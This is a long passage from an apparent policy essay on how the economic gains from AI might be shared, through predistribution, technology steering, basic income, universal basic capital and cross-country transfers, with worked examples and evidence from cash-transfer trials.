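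Access to AI raises people's incomes most while their competitors lack it. A bookkeeper who can serve 40 clients instead of 20 may earn twice as much, but only until other bookkeepers have the same tool. Huang and Manning also concede, in their earlier essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, that tax incentives favouring personal assistants over AI for large firms could slow growth for a time.

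Ownership gives people an income that doesn't depend on their wages. If a company grows from $100 billion to $2 trillion without issuing new shares, someone who invested $1,000 at the start has $20,000, and someone who waits until the end to invest misses that gain. Huang and Manning suggest giving truck drivers shares in the autonomous trucking companies that replace them, and selling bonds that pay citizens a fixed return plus a dividend from the national AI industry.

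But buying early is risky, because the share price already reflects the growth that investors expect, and many promising companies fail. People without savings can't buy shares at all. Early ownership therefore reduces inequality most when someone gives people the shares, or the money to buy them, and bears the cost now. As Britain's prime minister, David Cameron mocked predistribution as spending money before you have it. That criticism was unfair to Hacker, since minimum wages and competition policy cost the government little, but it is reasonable for training, computing power and shares.

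Huang and Manning's main precedent is the GI Bill, a 1944 law that gave American veterans education grants and help with home and business loans. They credit it with helping to create the largest middle class in American history, but don't mention who missed out. In *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (2003), the economists Sarah Turner and John Bound found that the law and military service substantially raised college attainment among white men and among Black men born outside the South. Black men from the South gained little, largely because segregated colleges had few places for them, so the racial gap in college attainment widened there.

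Huang and Manning also praise the Federal Housing Administration's mortgage loans for creating wealth that families still benefit from. For decades, that agency largely refused to insure mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, so residents there missed much of this wealth. An equal allowance for AI training could similarly fail the people who need it if they live far from good training.

### Whether AI helps less skilled workers most

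Giving everyone the same AI would narrow pay gaps most easily if it helped less skilled workers more. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, studied information about a business problem and wrote a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

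Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the gap was 0.139, because the less educated group improved by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.834.

Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the gap between the education groups widened again among people who had used the assistant, to 0.200, so the tool had made up for some differences in skill without removing them.

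Several workplace studies that Cruces and colleagues review found that less skilled workers gained more from AI. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found gains of about 43% for the weaker performers and 17% for the stronger ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced hardly gained.

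AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, average revenue and profit didn't change significantly, but the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost. Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. A plausible reason is that a support agent can often use a suggested answer as it is, while an entrepreneur has to judge which suggestions are good.

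AI agents, which can carry out a whole piece of work, may also favour experienced workers. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes a study of the programming tool Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Companies merged 39% more code changes into their software after Cursor made its agent the default. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter RDEL, reports that the study compared 24 organisations that had access with 8 that didn't. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas beginners accepted more code from older autocomplete tools. This is only weak evidence of a growing skill gap, because Schulz's article appears on Cursor's website and accepting more code isn't the same as producing better software.

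Agents may also make it harder for beginners to learn. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. Students with the agent got help completing the first task, but they understood their code less well and were poorly prepared to extend it alone. In the Argentine experiment, people who used AI heavily did much better in the follow-up if they had also put sustained effort into the task. A training programme could therefore teach people to use AI without giving them much skill of their own.

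Employers also have to be willing to hire beginners. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their US payroll study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. That put young workers in the most exposed occupations about 19% behind those in the least exposed, compared with 15% in July 2025. Most of the change came from reduced hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain.

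The update also gives more reason for caution about the cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring had made the original study more convincing, but they now depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

The productivity experiments can't detect changes in hiring. In the payroll data, young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment rose in jobs that depend more on practice and mentoring. This suggests skills funding would help more if it supported apprenticeships and paid first jobs than if it supported courses alone.

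### Steering the technology itself

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) also propose changing which AI tools companies build. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

They imagine three tools for aircraft maintenance. The first gives such detailed instructions that almost anyone can repair a plane, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no existing workers to displace.

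Acemoglu and colleagues think technology is unambiguously good for workers only when it creates new tasks, as the spacecraft tool does. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But after 1980, much of the new work required more education than displaced factory and office workers had.

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to this definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability can make that ability less valuable. Gans points out that schools do this too. Teaching everyone to read reduced the advantage of those who already could, but nobody thinks it was bad for workers.

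Taxi driving is a good test of the disagreement. With ride-hailing apps, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' figures, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers. (Their main text gives the rise as around 60%, but these figures imply 170%.) Relative to average pay, drivers' combined earnings more than doubled even though the average driver earned less. Acemoglu and colleagues don't call this pro-worker, but Gans has a fair point that it may have helped more workers than it hurt.

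Their stronger argument is that companies sometimes choose a technology because it weakens their workers' bargaining power. Suppose a factory earns $10 million a year before wages, and skilled workers receive $6 million because nobody else can run the machines. One AI tool would raise earnings to $11 million, but the workers would still receive 60%, so the owners would keep $4.4 million. Another would cut earnings to $9.5 million but let the factory hire cheaper staff for $4 million, so the owners would keep $5.5 million. The owners would choose the second tool, even though the factory would produce less.

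Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame AI developers' business models and the field's ambition to build machines that outperform people at everything. They rely on anecdotes for their claim that companies invest too little in tools that help workers, so the size of the problem is unclear.

### When steering beats transfers

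If governments could redistribute money without waste, they could let companies maximise output and compensate the losers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows this in a model where AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace and raises the pay of workers whose skills complement it. A transfer can leave everyone better off. But the model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so the transfer wastes nothing.

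Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, start from the opposite assumption, that the government can't make transfers at all and can influence incomes only through the choice of technology. It should then keep adjusting the technology until

Σ θᵢ × u′(cᵢ) × Δincomeᵢ = 0.

Here Δincomeᵢ is the effect of a small further change in technology on person i's income, u′(cᵢ) is how much an extra dollar is worth to that person, and θᵢ is the weight the government gives them. An extra dollar is usually worth more to a poor person, so the government accepts some loss of output to raise low incomes.

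Most governments are somewhere between these two cases. Suppose one technology produces 200, with 140 going to owners and 60 to workers, while another produces 190, with 110 going to owners and 80 to workers. The government wants workers to have 80. If transfers cost nothing, it should choose the first technology and move 20 to workers, which leaves owners with 120. If half the money is lost through administration, tax avoidance and reduced investment, delivering 20 costs owners 40 and leaves them with 100, less than the 110 they would get from the second technology. In this example, steering is the better choice whenever more than a third of the money is lost.

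Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, add that the case for steering grows at first as AI reduces the value of labour, then weakens beyond a critical point. Suppose AI improves until the most productive technology yields 400, with only 20 going to workers, while a technology that keeps workers at 80 yields 220. If half the money transferred is lost, raising workers from 20 to 80 would cost the owners 120 and leave them with 260, compared with 140 under the worker-friendly technology. Transfers are now the better choice because steering gives up so much output.

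Making workers more productive doesn't always raise their pay, either. In the 2021 model, improving the machines helps workers more if people and machines are poor substitutes, with an elasticity below 1. For example, a better cement mixer can leave a building site short of bricklayers, while a tool that doubles each bricklayer's speed may reduce the number the site needs. The effect also depends on demand. If AI halves the time needed to prepare a tax return, people won't file more returns, so fewer preparers may be needed.

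### Whether governments can choose the direction

To steer well, a government needs some idea of how a tool will affect jobs, which is hard to know in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that advises cleaners and checks their work with the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They suspect the underlying technology is much the same. The cleaners' assistant is better for workers because its designers want to support them, but an employer could later use it to monitor them more closely. Acemoglu and colleagues admit they can't tell which approach will prevail.

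Gans thinks economists should identify what the market fails to price before they promote particular technologies. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that millions of business decisions determine a technology's effects, and that no plan from Washington can neatly direct those decisions.

Acemoglu took a middle position in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He thinks companies and scientists are better at experimenting than governments, but that the market can still push their work in a harmful direction. A government could correct the incentive without choosing the products. For example, it could tax hiring and training at the same rate as investment in software, which would require no forecast about any particular tool. The factory example also partly answers Gans, because it shows why owners might choose a technology that produces less.

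In health care and education, the government can't avoid choosing, because it pays for so much of what those sectors buy. Public insurance covered 43% of US health spending in 2023, or $2.1 trillion, and public money makes up 92% of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could pay nurse practitioners for AI-supported care. States would also need to loosen licensing rules that reserve some of this work for doctors.

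Congress has used public money this way before. In 2009, when it introduced payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, about 10% of US hospitals had them, and nearly all did within a decade. However, officials knew which product they wanted. Getting hospitals to buy a diagnostic tool would probably be just as easy, but it would be harder to ensure that they used it to give nurses more responsibility instead of hiring fewer of them.

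### Competition and bargaining power

Acemoglu and colleagues want competition authorities to look harder at mergers and at prices set low to drive out rivals. They argue that start-ups tend to build what the largest AI companies want to buy, so a less concentrated industry might produce a wider range of tools. Competition would also pass more of the gains to customers through lower prices. Lower prices would reduce the dividends that wider share ownership is meant to provide, but people who own few shares would usually gain more from the lower prices than they lost in dividends.

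Workers also lose out when employers face little competition. Suppose a nurse's work is worth $50 an hour to the only hospital in town, which pays $35 because moving away would be costly for the nurse. A union or a minimum wage could raise the nurse's pay to $45, and the hospital would still gain from employing them. Hacker says economists have found that such employers can hold wages far below the value of what workers produce.

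In the same radio programme, the law professor Alex Raskolnikov asked whether wider unionisation would harm efficiency too much to be worthwhile. Hacker answered that unions should bargain for whole sectors, so that firms paying union wages don't lose business to firms that pay less. He also doubted that better pay in hotels or hair salons would make the country less competitive.

His answer works better for foreign competition than for competition from machines. If AI can do the nurse's paperwork for $10 an hour, the hospital has more reason to buy it if the nurse earns $45 rather than $35. Higher pay can even encourage the wasteful automation in the factory example. Unions would therefore need some influence over how employers use AI as well as over wages. Hollywood's screenwriters sought both in their 2023 strike.

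### If AI can do nearly all work

The most serious objection to predistribution is that most of these measures assume people still have work to sell. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, employers won't pay an accountant much more than that for the same work, however well trained the accountant is. Free access to AI wouldn't restore the lost income, because anyone could start the same AI-run business, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of running it. Most of the profit would go to whoever owned the scarce things these businesses needed, such as chips, land and power.

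Huang and Manning reply that predistribution would matter even more in that future. People could own a share of the AI, have it work for them, or use it for things other than earning money. This is a good defence of ownership, but it implies that skills and tools would no longer provide much income. A personal allocation of computing power could still be valuable if computing remained scarce and people could sell what they didn't use, but it would then be another form of capital.

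| Measure | AI mainly helps people work | AI replaces many workers but still needs some | AI does nearly all work more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Raise pay where employers need them | Help some people move to the remaining jobs | Add little income |
| Access to AI tools | Raises income until competitors catch up | Helps some people start businesses | Useful in daily life, but earns little |
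| Steering technology | Can raise demand for workers | Worth most if transfers are wasteful | Costs too much output |
| Bargaining power | Moves pay closer to what the work is worth | Protects some pay, but may speed up automation | Workers have little to bargain with |
| Competition policy | Lowers prices and can raise pay | Mostly lowers prices | Lowers prices, but people need another income |
| Early ownership | Adds a little to pay | Replaces part of lost pay | Becomes the main source of market income |

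The size of people's holdings would matter a great deal in the last column. If nearly all income went to owners and the public held 5% of the capital, that stake would provide about 5% of all income. Workers in the United States now receive about half of all income, so a stake that looks generous as a supplement to wages would be far too small to replace them.

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that can do everything is still distant, and that it would be foolish to plan for that future alone. Their confidence rests partly on AI being too unreliable to work without an expert. That assumption looks less safe as agents take on longer tasks, but the advice to prepare for several futures doesn't depend on their forecast. Korinek, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, would steer AI towards helping workers now, to allow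 time for larger changes. Meanwhile, he would set up a small universal payment that grows automatically as work's share of the economy's income falls.

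## What counts as a fair share, and in what form people receive it

A universal payment like the one Korinek suggests gives everyone the same amount. Most people would call that sharing the gains broadly, but they might say the same of a scheme that paid only the poorest tenth of humanity, or one that gave every newborn a block of shares. "Sharing broadly" covers at least five ideas of fairness, and each supports a different design. The table applies these ideas to $250 billion, slightly less than a signatory earning 2% of world output would owe in a year under the 2020 schedule.

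| Idea of fairness | What it asks for | Design it favours | What $250 billion would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum | Nobody lives below a set standard | Top-up payments or free basic services | Enough to lift people to the line, until the money runs out |
| An equal share | Everyone gets the same part of the gains | A dividend for every person | About $30 each |
| Priority to the worst off | A gain counts for more the poorer the person is | Cash for the very poorest | About $310 each for roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty |
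| Equal opportunity | Everyone starts life with similar chances | Schooling, or an account for each child | About $1,900 for each of the roughly 130 million babies born in a year |
| Freedom from dependence | Nobody can cut people off from what they live on | Assets that people own and control | $30 of shares each, paying about $1.20 a year |

The gap between a guaranteed minimum and an equal share widens as the economy grows. Suppose a country guarantees everyone $15,000 a year and its output then doubles. An equal share would double too, but the country could meet its guarantee by still paying $15,000, and owners could keep all of the growth. A company therefore commits to much less by promising that AI will leave nobody in poverty than by promising everyone a share.

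Freedom from dependence can conflict with both. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. By that standard, a cheque for $12,000 a year that a government could cancel may be worse than $100,000 of shares that pay $4,000 a year and that nobody can take back. Someone who mainly wants everyone housed and fed would choose the cheque because it pays more.

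### Dividing $250 billion

The choice between $30 for everyone and $310 for the poorest depends partly on how much good a dollar does at different incomes. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so raising someone's income from c to c + x increases their welfare by ln(1 + x/c). Under this assumption, a 10% rise in income does everyone the same amount of good, and an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for someone living on $400 a year as for someone living on $40,000.

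The next table divides the world into three rough groups. The lowest income, $400 a year, is Kenya's extreme poverty line, according to *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, a post from the charity GiveDirectly. The other incomes are illustrative.

| Income per year | People | Gain per person from $30 for everyone | Gain per person from $310 for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.8 billion | 0.072 | 0.57 |
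| $2,000 | 3.5 billion | 0.015 | None |
| $25,000 | 4 billion | 0.001 | None |
| Total gain | 8.3 billion | 115 million | 460 million |

Paying only the poorest does about four times as much good by this measure, but it costs more to organise. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, point out that targeting makes people queue and can take away their dignity, and that officials often miss the people they most want to reach. Even if a fifth of the money went on finding the poorest and the programme still missed a quarter of them, the other 600 million would get about $333 each. The total gain would be about 364 million, still three times that of an equal split with no administrative costs.

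The formula depends only on people's incomes. An accountant whose income falls from $60,000 to $20,000 loses 1.1 units of welfare, and making up the loss costs $40,000. The same $40,000 would give $310 to 129 people in extreme poverty and add about 74 units. A fund that followed the formula would therefore never compensate anyone in a rich country for losing a job to AI while extreme poverty remained. Many supporters of sharing AI gains want to compensate these workers. They could say that AI caused the accountant's loss, or that a government owes more to its own citizens, but neither reason affects the result under logarithmic utility. Nor does it matter under the formula whether people depend on someone else's goodwill. The formula also counts a unit of welfare equally whoever gets it, so it favours the poor only because money does more for them, whereas someone who gives priority to the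 worst off would also give more weight to each unit of welfare they gain.

### Who has a claim on the gains

The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, calls for a permanent income floor because everyone helped make AI. It cites humanity's shared knowledge, publicly funded research, and the words, pictures and music that developers used for training. Each of these contributions would justify paying different people.

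Shared knowledge is a reason to pay everyone alive an equal amount, since nobody living can take credit for writing or arithmetic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a Nobel laureate in economics, made a general version of this argument in 2000. He compared the richest countries with the poorest and estimated that about 90% of rich countries' income comes from "social capital", which includes accumulated knowledge. One reply is that people in the same country inherit the same knowledge, so it can't explain why one of them built a successful company and another didn't.

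Public funding of the research behind AI is a reason to pay the taxpayers who provided it. By that argument, Americans would have a strong claim and Kenyans almost none. Even the American claim is weakened because the US government mostly let researchers publish their results for anyone to use and didn't ask for a share.

The argument that people are owed for their training data supports paying each person in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose developers used 10 trillion words and owed $250 billion for them, or 2.5 cents a word. A writer with a million words online would receive $25,000, and a farmer who had never written anything would receive nothing. Copyright already works somewhat like this. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend"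 at the Center* (Knight, 2026) reports that Talarico, a 2026 Senate candidate, demanded "royalty checks" for the use of people's ideas. But he wanted every citizen to own a piece of the AI companies, which fits the argument from shared knowledge better.

A claim based on data could also raise very little. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels describe a plan for a "data dividend" in California. Consultants for the Californian plan modelled a 1% tax on revenue from targeted advertising, sales of personal data and platforms that connect users. Based on 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian. Including AI would raise that figure. A higher rate would too, but companies might then leave the state.

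Founders and investors can answer that everyone had access to the same research and websites, and that they paid for the computers and risked losing their money. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if people acquire their property fairly and others pay them voluntarily, the result is fair however unequal it is. Customers benefit too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers.

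Both arguments are weaker if AI developers took material without permission or face little competition. Nozick's defence covers only property acquired fairly, and a company with few rivals could keep far more than 2%. A reasonable compromise would leave investors the return they needed to invest, allowing for failed ventures, and share the rest. But as with an excess profits tax, it is hard to tell how much return was necessary. No argument on either side determines what percentage of the rest the public should get.

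### Whether an income can replace a job

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects work to become optional within 20 years, with a "universal high income" for everyone. Berggruen and Gardels call basic income a handout that leaves people without purpose and divides society into givers and takers. They would rather give people capital whose returns they can live on. Ownership might well reduce resentment, since few people look down on someone who lives on a pension fund. But it doesn't give people a purpose, because someone who gets $12,000 a year in dividends has just as much time to fill as someone who gets it from the government.

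Some of the harm of unemployment comes from the expectation that people should have a job. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no work. If AI made it normal to have no job, being without one might hurt less for the same reason. But this may not hold for a 22-year-old who never gets a first job, because most retirees have a working life to look back on.

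The disagreement affects how a society should spend the money. People who mainly miss the income need a payment, while those who miss the work itself might gain more from the caregiving and teaching jobs that Sperling wants to fund, or from a shorter working week that spreads the remaining work among more people.

### How much control each form gives people

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compare ways of sharing income in a future where AI might do nearly all work. They examine how much control each proposal gives people over the capital that would then produce most income, not how much money it would distribute.

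Philanthropy gives people no control. A universal basic income gives them a little, because they vote for a government that can tax and regulate companies. With a public wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by giving people their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes that don't pass through the state. Trammell and Ho imagine giving people the machines themselves, with switches to shut them down, so that people could stop production as striking workers do. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly, but use it to show how far control could go.

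By this measure, a windfall clause is close to philanthropy. The contract would make the payments more secure than donations, but the recipients would have no say over the company.

| Form | Say over the capital | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Through elections | People buy what they need most | Prices may rise where supply is fixed |
| Free services | Through elections | Can provide what markets don't | People can't exchange them for something they want more |
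| State fund's dividend | The state votes the shares | One large, professionally managed stake | Politicians control the payments |
| Personal capital | People own the shares and may vote them | Hard for a government to take back | Small holdings pay little |
| Computing credits | None, unless shares come with them | Direct access to AI | The provider may set the terms |

Cash is most useful when what people need is available to buy. If a city has 100,000 flats and builds no more, giving every tenant $500 a month may mostly raise rents, so the money would go to landlords. Building flats would help tenants more. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that ran one of the largest American cash trials, found that $1,000 a month couldn't by itself solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

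One of Trammell and Ho's three reasons why a state might hand out assets instead of cash is that people might save too little of the cash or invest it badly. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month spent nearly all of it, but that may be sensible for people with urgent needs. Giving people shares would help only if they kept them. Many Russians quickly sold the privatisation vouchers that the state gave them in 1992, and ownership of industry soon became highly concentrated. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling shares to pay for an operation.

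Another reason to spread ownership is that a few owners who control most of the capital may gain too much political influence, so each person who owns some helps protect everyone else. This is the best argument for ownership for anyone who values freedom from dependence. Yet one American with an equal share of a company would have one vote in 341 million, and non-voting shares would give no control. Shareholders would have to vote together to have any influence, and a state fund already votes its shares together.

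The last reason is that a large fund can buy and manage assets more cheaply. It can also invest in private companies that won't take $500 from an individual. This too favours a state fund over personal accounts, so the main argument left for having people own assets directly is distrust of the state.

### Personal accounts and computing credits

Supporting a person from investment returns takes a lot of capital. At a 4% payout, an income of $1,000 a month requires $300,000. Giving every American that much capital would take about $102 trillion, compared with the $7 trillion in Sanders's proposed fund. Paying every American $1,000 a month in cash instead would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or roughly a third of what American workers earned in 2024.

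Most plans for universal basic capital start small and let the money grow. The government now puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. At 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by age 18. A child whose parents add the maximum every year would have about $143,000, so the accounts could leave rich children with about 60 times as much as poor children.

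Gardels, in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, would fund the accounts after 2028 with a yearly levy of about 1% of the market value of large technology companies, possibly payable in shares. A 1% levy on the companies Sanders estimates are worth $14 trillion would raise $140 billion a year, or about $410 per American. If everyone received that much each year for 30 years and earned 5% a year on it, each person would have about $27,000, enough to pay out about $1,100 a year. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, would give technology shares to adults as well.

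Berggruen and Gardels also admire Australia's compulsory retirement accounts, which now hold more than the country produces in a year. But employers and employees pay into them out of wages, so someone who never finds a job builds up nothing.

Sam Altman has suggested a different asset, "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind a future AI model to use, resell or donate, as TechSpot reported. Its value would depend on how a slice was defined. A fixed 100 hours on a chip that rents for $3 an hour is worth $300, but only $30 if the price falls by 90%. A fixed fraction of all computing power would hold its value better, because the total would grow as the price fell. If people could resell their slice freely, they would have something close to cash, but otherwise they would have to accept the provider's terms. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design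 your safety net*, Weeks fears that such credits would make people dependent on companies instead of giving them rights as citizens.

### What cash trials in the United States found

OpenResearch's trial gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas and Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payments raised it by 40%. Nearly everyone answered the surveys, which is unusual for this kind of trial.

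Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and that the share working or looking for work fell by 4.1 percentage points. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than in the comparison group. Their partners also worked less, so each dollar of payment reduced the household's other income by 28 cents, leaving the household about $8,200 a year better off. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and they didn't find better jobs.

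Recipients were happier than the comparison group in the first year but not in the second or third, and *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and food security. Parents did spend more on their children and reported supervising them more closely, according to OpenResearch. Another trial, Baby's First Years, gave one group of poor mothers $333 a month and a second group $20. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Does extra pay help poor families?* reports that the trial found no evidence of a difference in development between the two groups' children.

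Smaller trials look better for employment, but they are less reliable. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 assigned people at random and reported employment. Across those 30, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest it fell by 3.2 points. Half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out of the research, so chance and missing answers could easily explain the more favourable average.

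Some benefits may take decades to appear, or never appear in the statistics. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) cites research on American families who received cash in the 1930s, whose children lived about a year longer. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) says that a reporter who followed people receiving about $1,300 a month in the San Francisco area saw the money pay for small things that mattered greatly to them. These accounts are useful, but they can't show what would have happened without the payments.

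### Larger effects in poorer countries

GiveDirectly's trial in rural Kenya compares three ways of paying every adult in a village. In some villages each adult receives $22.50 a month for 12 years, in others each received the same amount for two years, and in others each received about $500 at the start. The 12-year version pays $270 a year, so the $310 in the earlier example would cover a slightly larger payment for everyone in extreme poverty.

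Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages when all three groups had received roughly the same amount. Villages with the 12-year promise had 25% more businesses outside farming than villages without payments, and the net revenue of all businesses was more than 50% higher. People did less wage work but more work for themselves, so total work hardly changed. Reports of depression fell substantially. The lump sum did at least as much for businesses, probably because people could buy stock or equipment immediately, though it improved mental health less. The two-year payments had the smallest effect on businesses.

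These results fit the logarithmic assumption fairly well. By that measure, $270 does more for a Kenyan living on $400 a year than $12,000 does for an American household on $29,900. The results are also consistent with a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found clear gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, food and the amount people worked (Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*).

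The gains can also last, though not steadily. In early results GiveDirectly reports from another Kenyan programme, households spent about 12% more up to seven years after receiving a lump sum. In Uganda, young people who received business grants were ahead for four years, but most of their lead had disappeared after nine. It returned for men during the pandemic, when they were better able to keep their work. GiveDirectly has an interest in these findings, and the Kenyan results aren't published yet.

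### What a temporary payment can show about a permanent one

Alaska's dividend is the nearest American example of a permanent payment to everyone. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Evidence from lottery winners had suggested that employment would fall by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think the difference arose mainly because Alaskans spent the dividend locally, which created jobs.

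Alaska's dividend averages about $3,900 a year per family, so few people could stop working because of it. Most of the money comes from investments outside the state, whereas a national basic income funded by taxes would move spending power from some residents to others and would probably create fewer jobs.

In Kenya, people with ten years of payments left started more businesses than people whose payments were about to end, although both groups had received the same amount. Short trials may therefore miss some of the investment that a lasting income would encourage. They may also understate how many people would stop working, because someone with only three years of payments will need a job again when they end. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners who cut their earnings by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, a far larger cut than in OpenResearch's trial.

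A small trial also doesn't have to raise the money from the people it studies. In *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, Landry (2024) lists financing among the decisions that pilots can avoid but a permanent programme can't. In *Universal Basic Income*, Daruich and Fernández (2020) modelled a permanent payment together with the taxes to fund it. In their model, older people gained, but younger people and future generations lost heavily. In a later version of the paper, Daruich and Fernández (2024) traced most of the harm to changes in how much parents invested in their children's skills. That harm would be serious in today's economy, but smaller if AI made most of those skills worth little in the job market.

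If a basic income leads people to work fewer hours, output and tax revenue fall when employers need their labor, but hardly anything is lost when AI can do the work at lower cost. In that second case, however, many recipients would have no wage to add to the payment. Households in OpenResearch's study received $12,000 a year on top of an average income of $29,900. On its own, $12,000 is below the official American poverty line for one person.

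The trials are more useful for judging temporary help after a job loss. *Right on Time* (2026), a review of American pilots by Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, finds that cash has its largest and most consistent effects during transitions, such as the birth of a child or a serious illness. The finding would suit a programme that supports people while they look for new work, but it is much less informative about what happens when there is no new work to find.

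A closer test would promise whole American towns a basic income for 12 years, as GiveDirectly did in Kenya. Paying 10,000 adults in one town $1,000 a month each would cost $1.44 billion over the 12 years, about three times what all 122 American pilots planned to pay.

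## Sharing gains between countries

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the windfall clause to benefit people everywhere, but most of the taxes and funds that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would pay only citizens of the country where the AI companies are based. Sanders told reporters that AI's benefits "will be shared by the American people", according to Gadget Review's *Bernie Sanders New AI Bill Could Give Americans $1,000 Every Year*. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would also give stakes to Americans.

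That fits poorly with Sanders's own argument. His bill says that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", but Americans are about 4% of humanity. His fund would pay each American about $1,030 a year. If everyone in the world shared the same money, each person would get about $42 a year.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in developing it. They base this on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, shared knowledge and unfair global economic rules. They accept that no single argument is enough. The human rights argument, for example, no longer applies once people have what they need for a decent life, however rich the owners of AI become.

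A poorer country could try to buy its own share, since Trammell and Ho point out that a state fund can collect dividends from a company wherever it does business. But poorer countries don't have the money for this. A 5% stake in the companies in Sanders's estimate would pay each American $82 a year. To pay its people the same amount, a country of 50 million would need about $102 billion of shares. Kenya has slightly more people than that, and its economy produces about $130 billion a year.

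### Losing cheap labour as a route to growth

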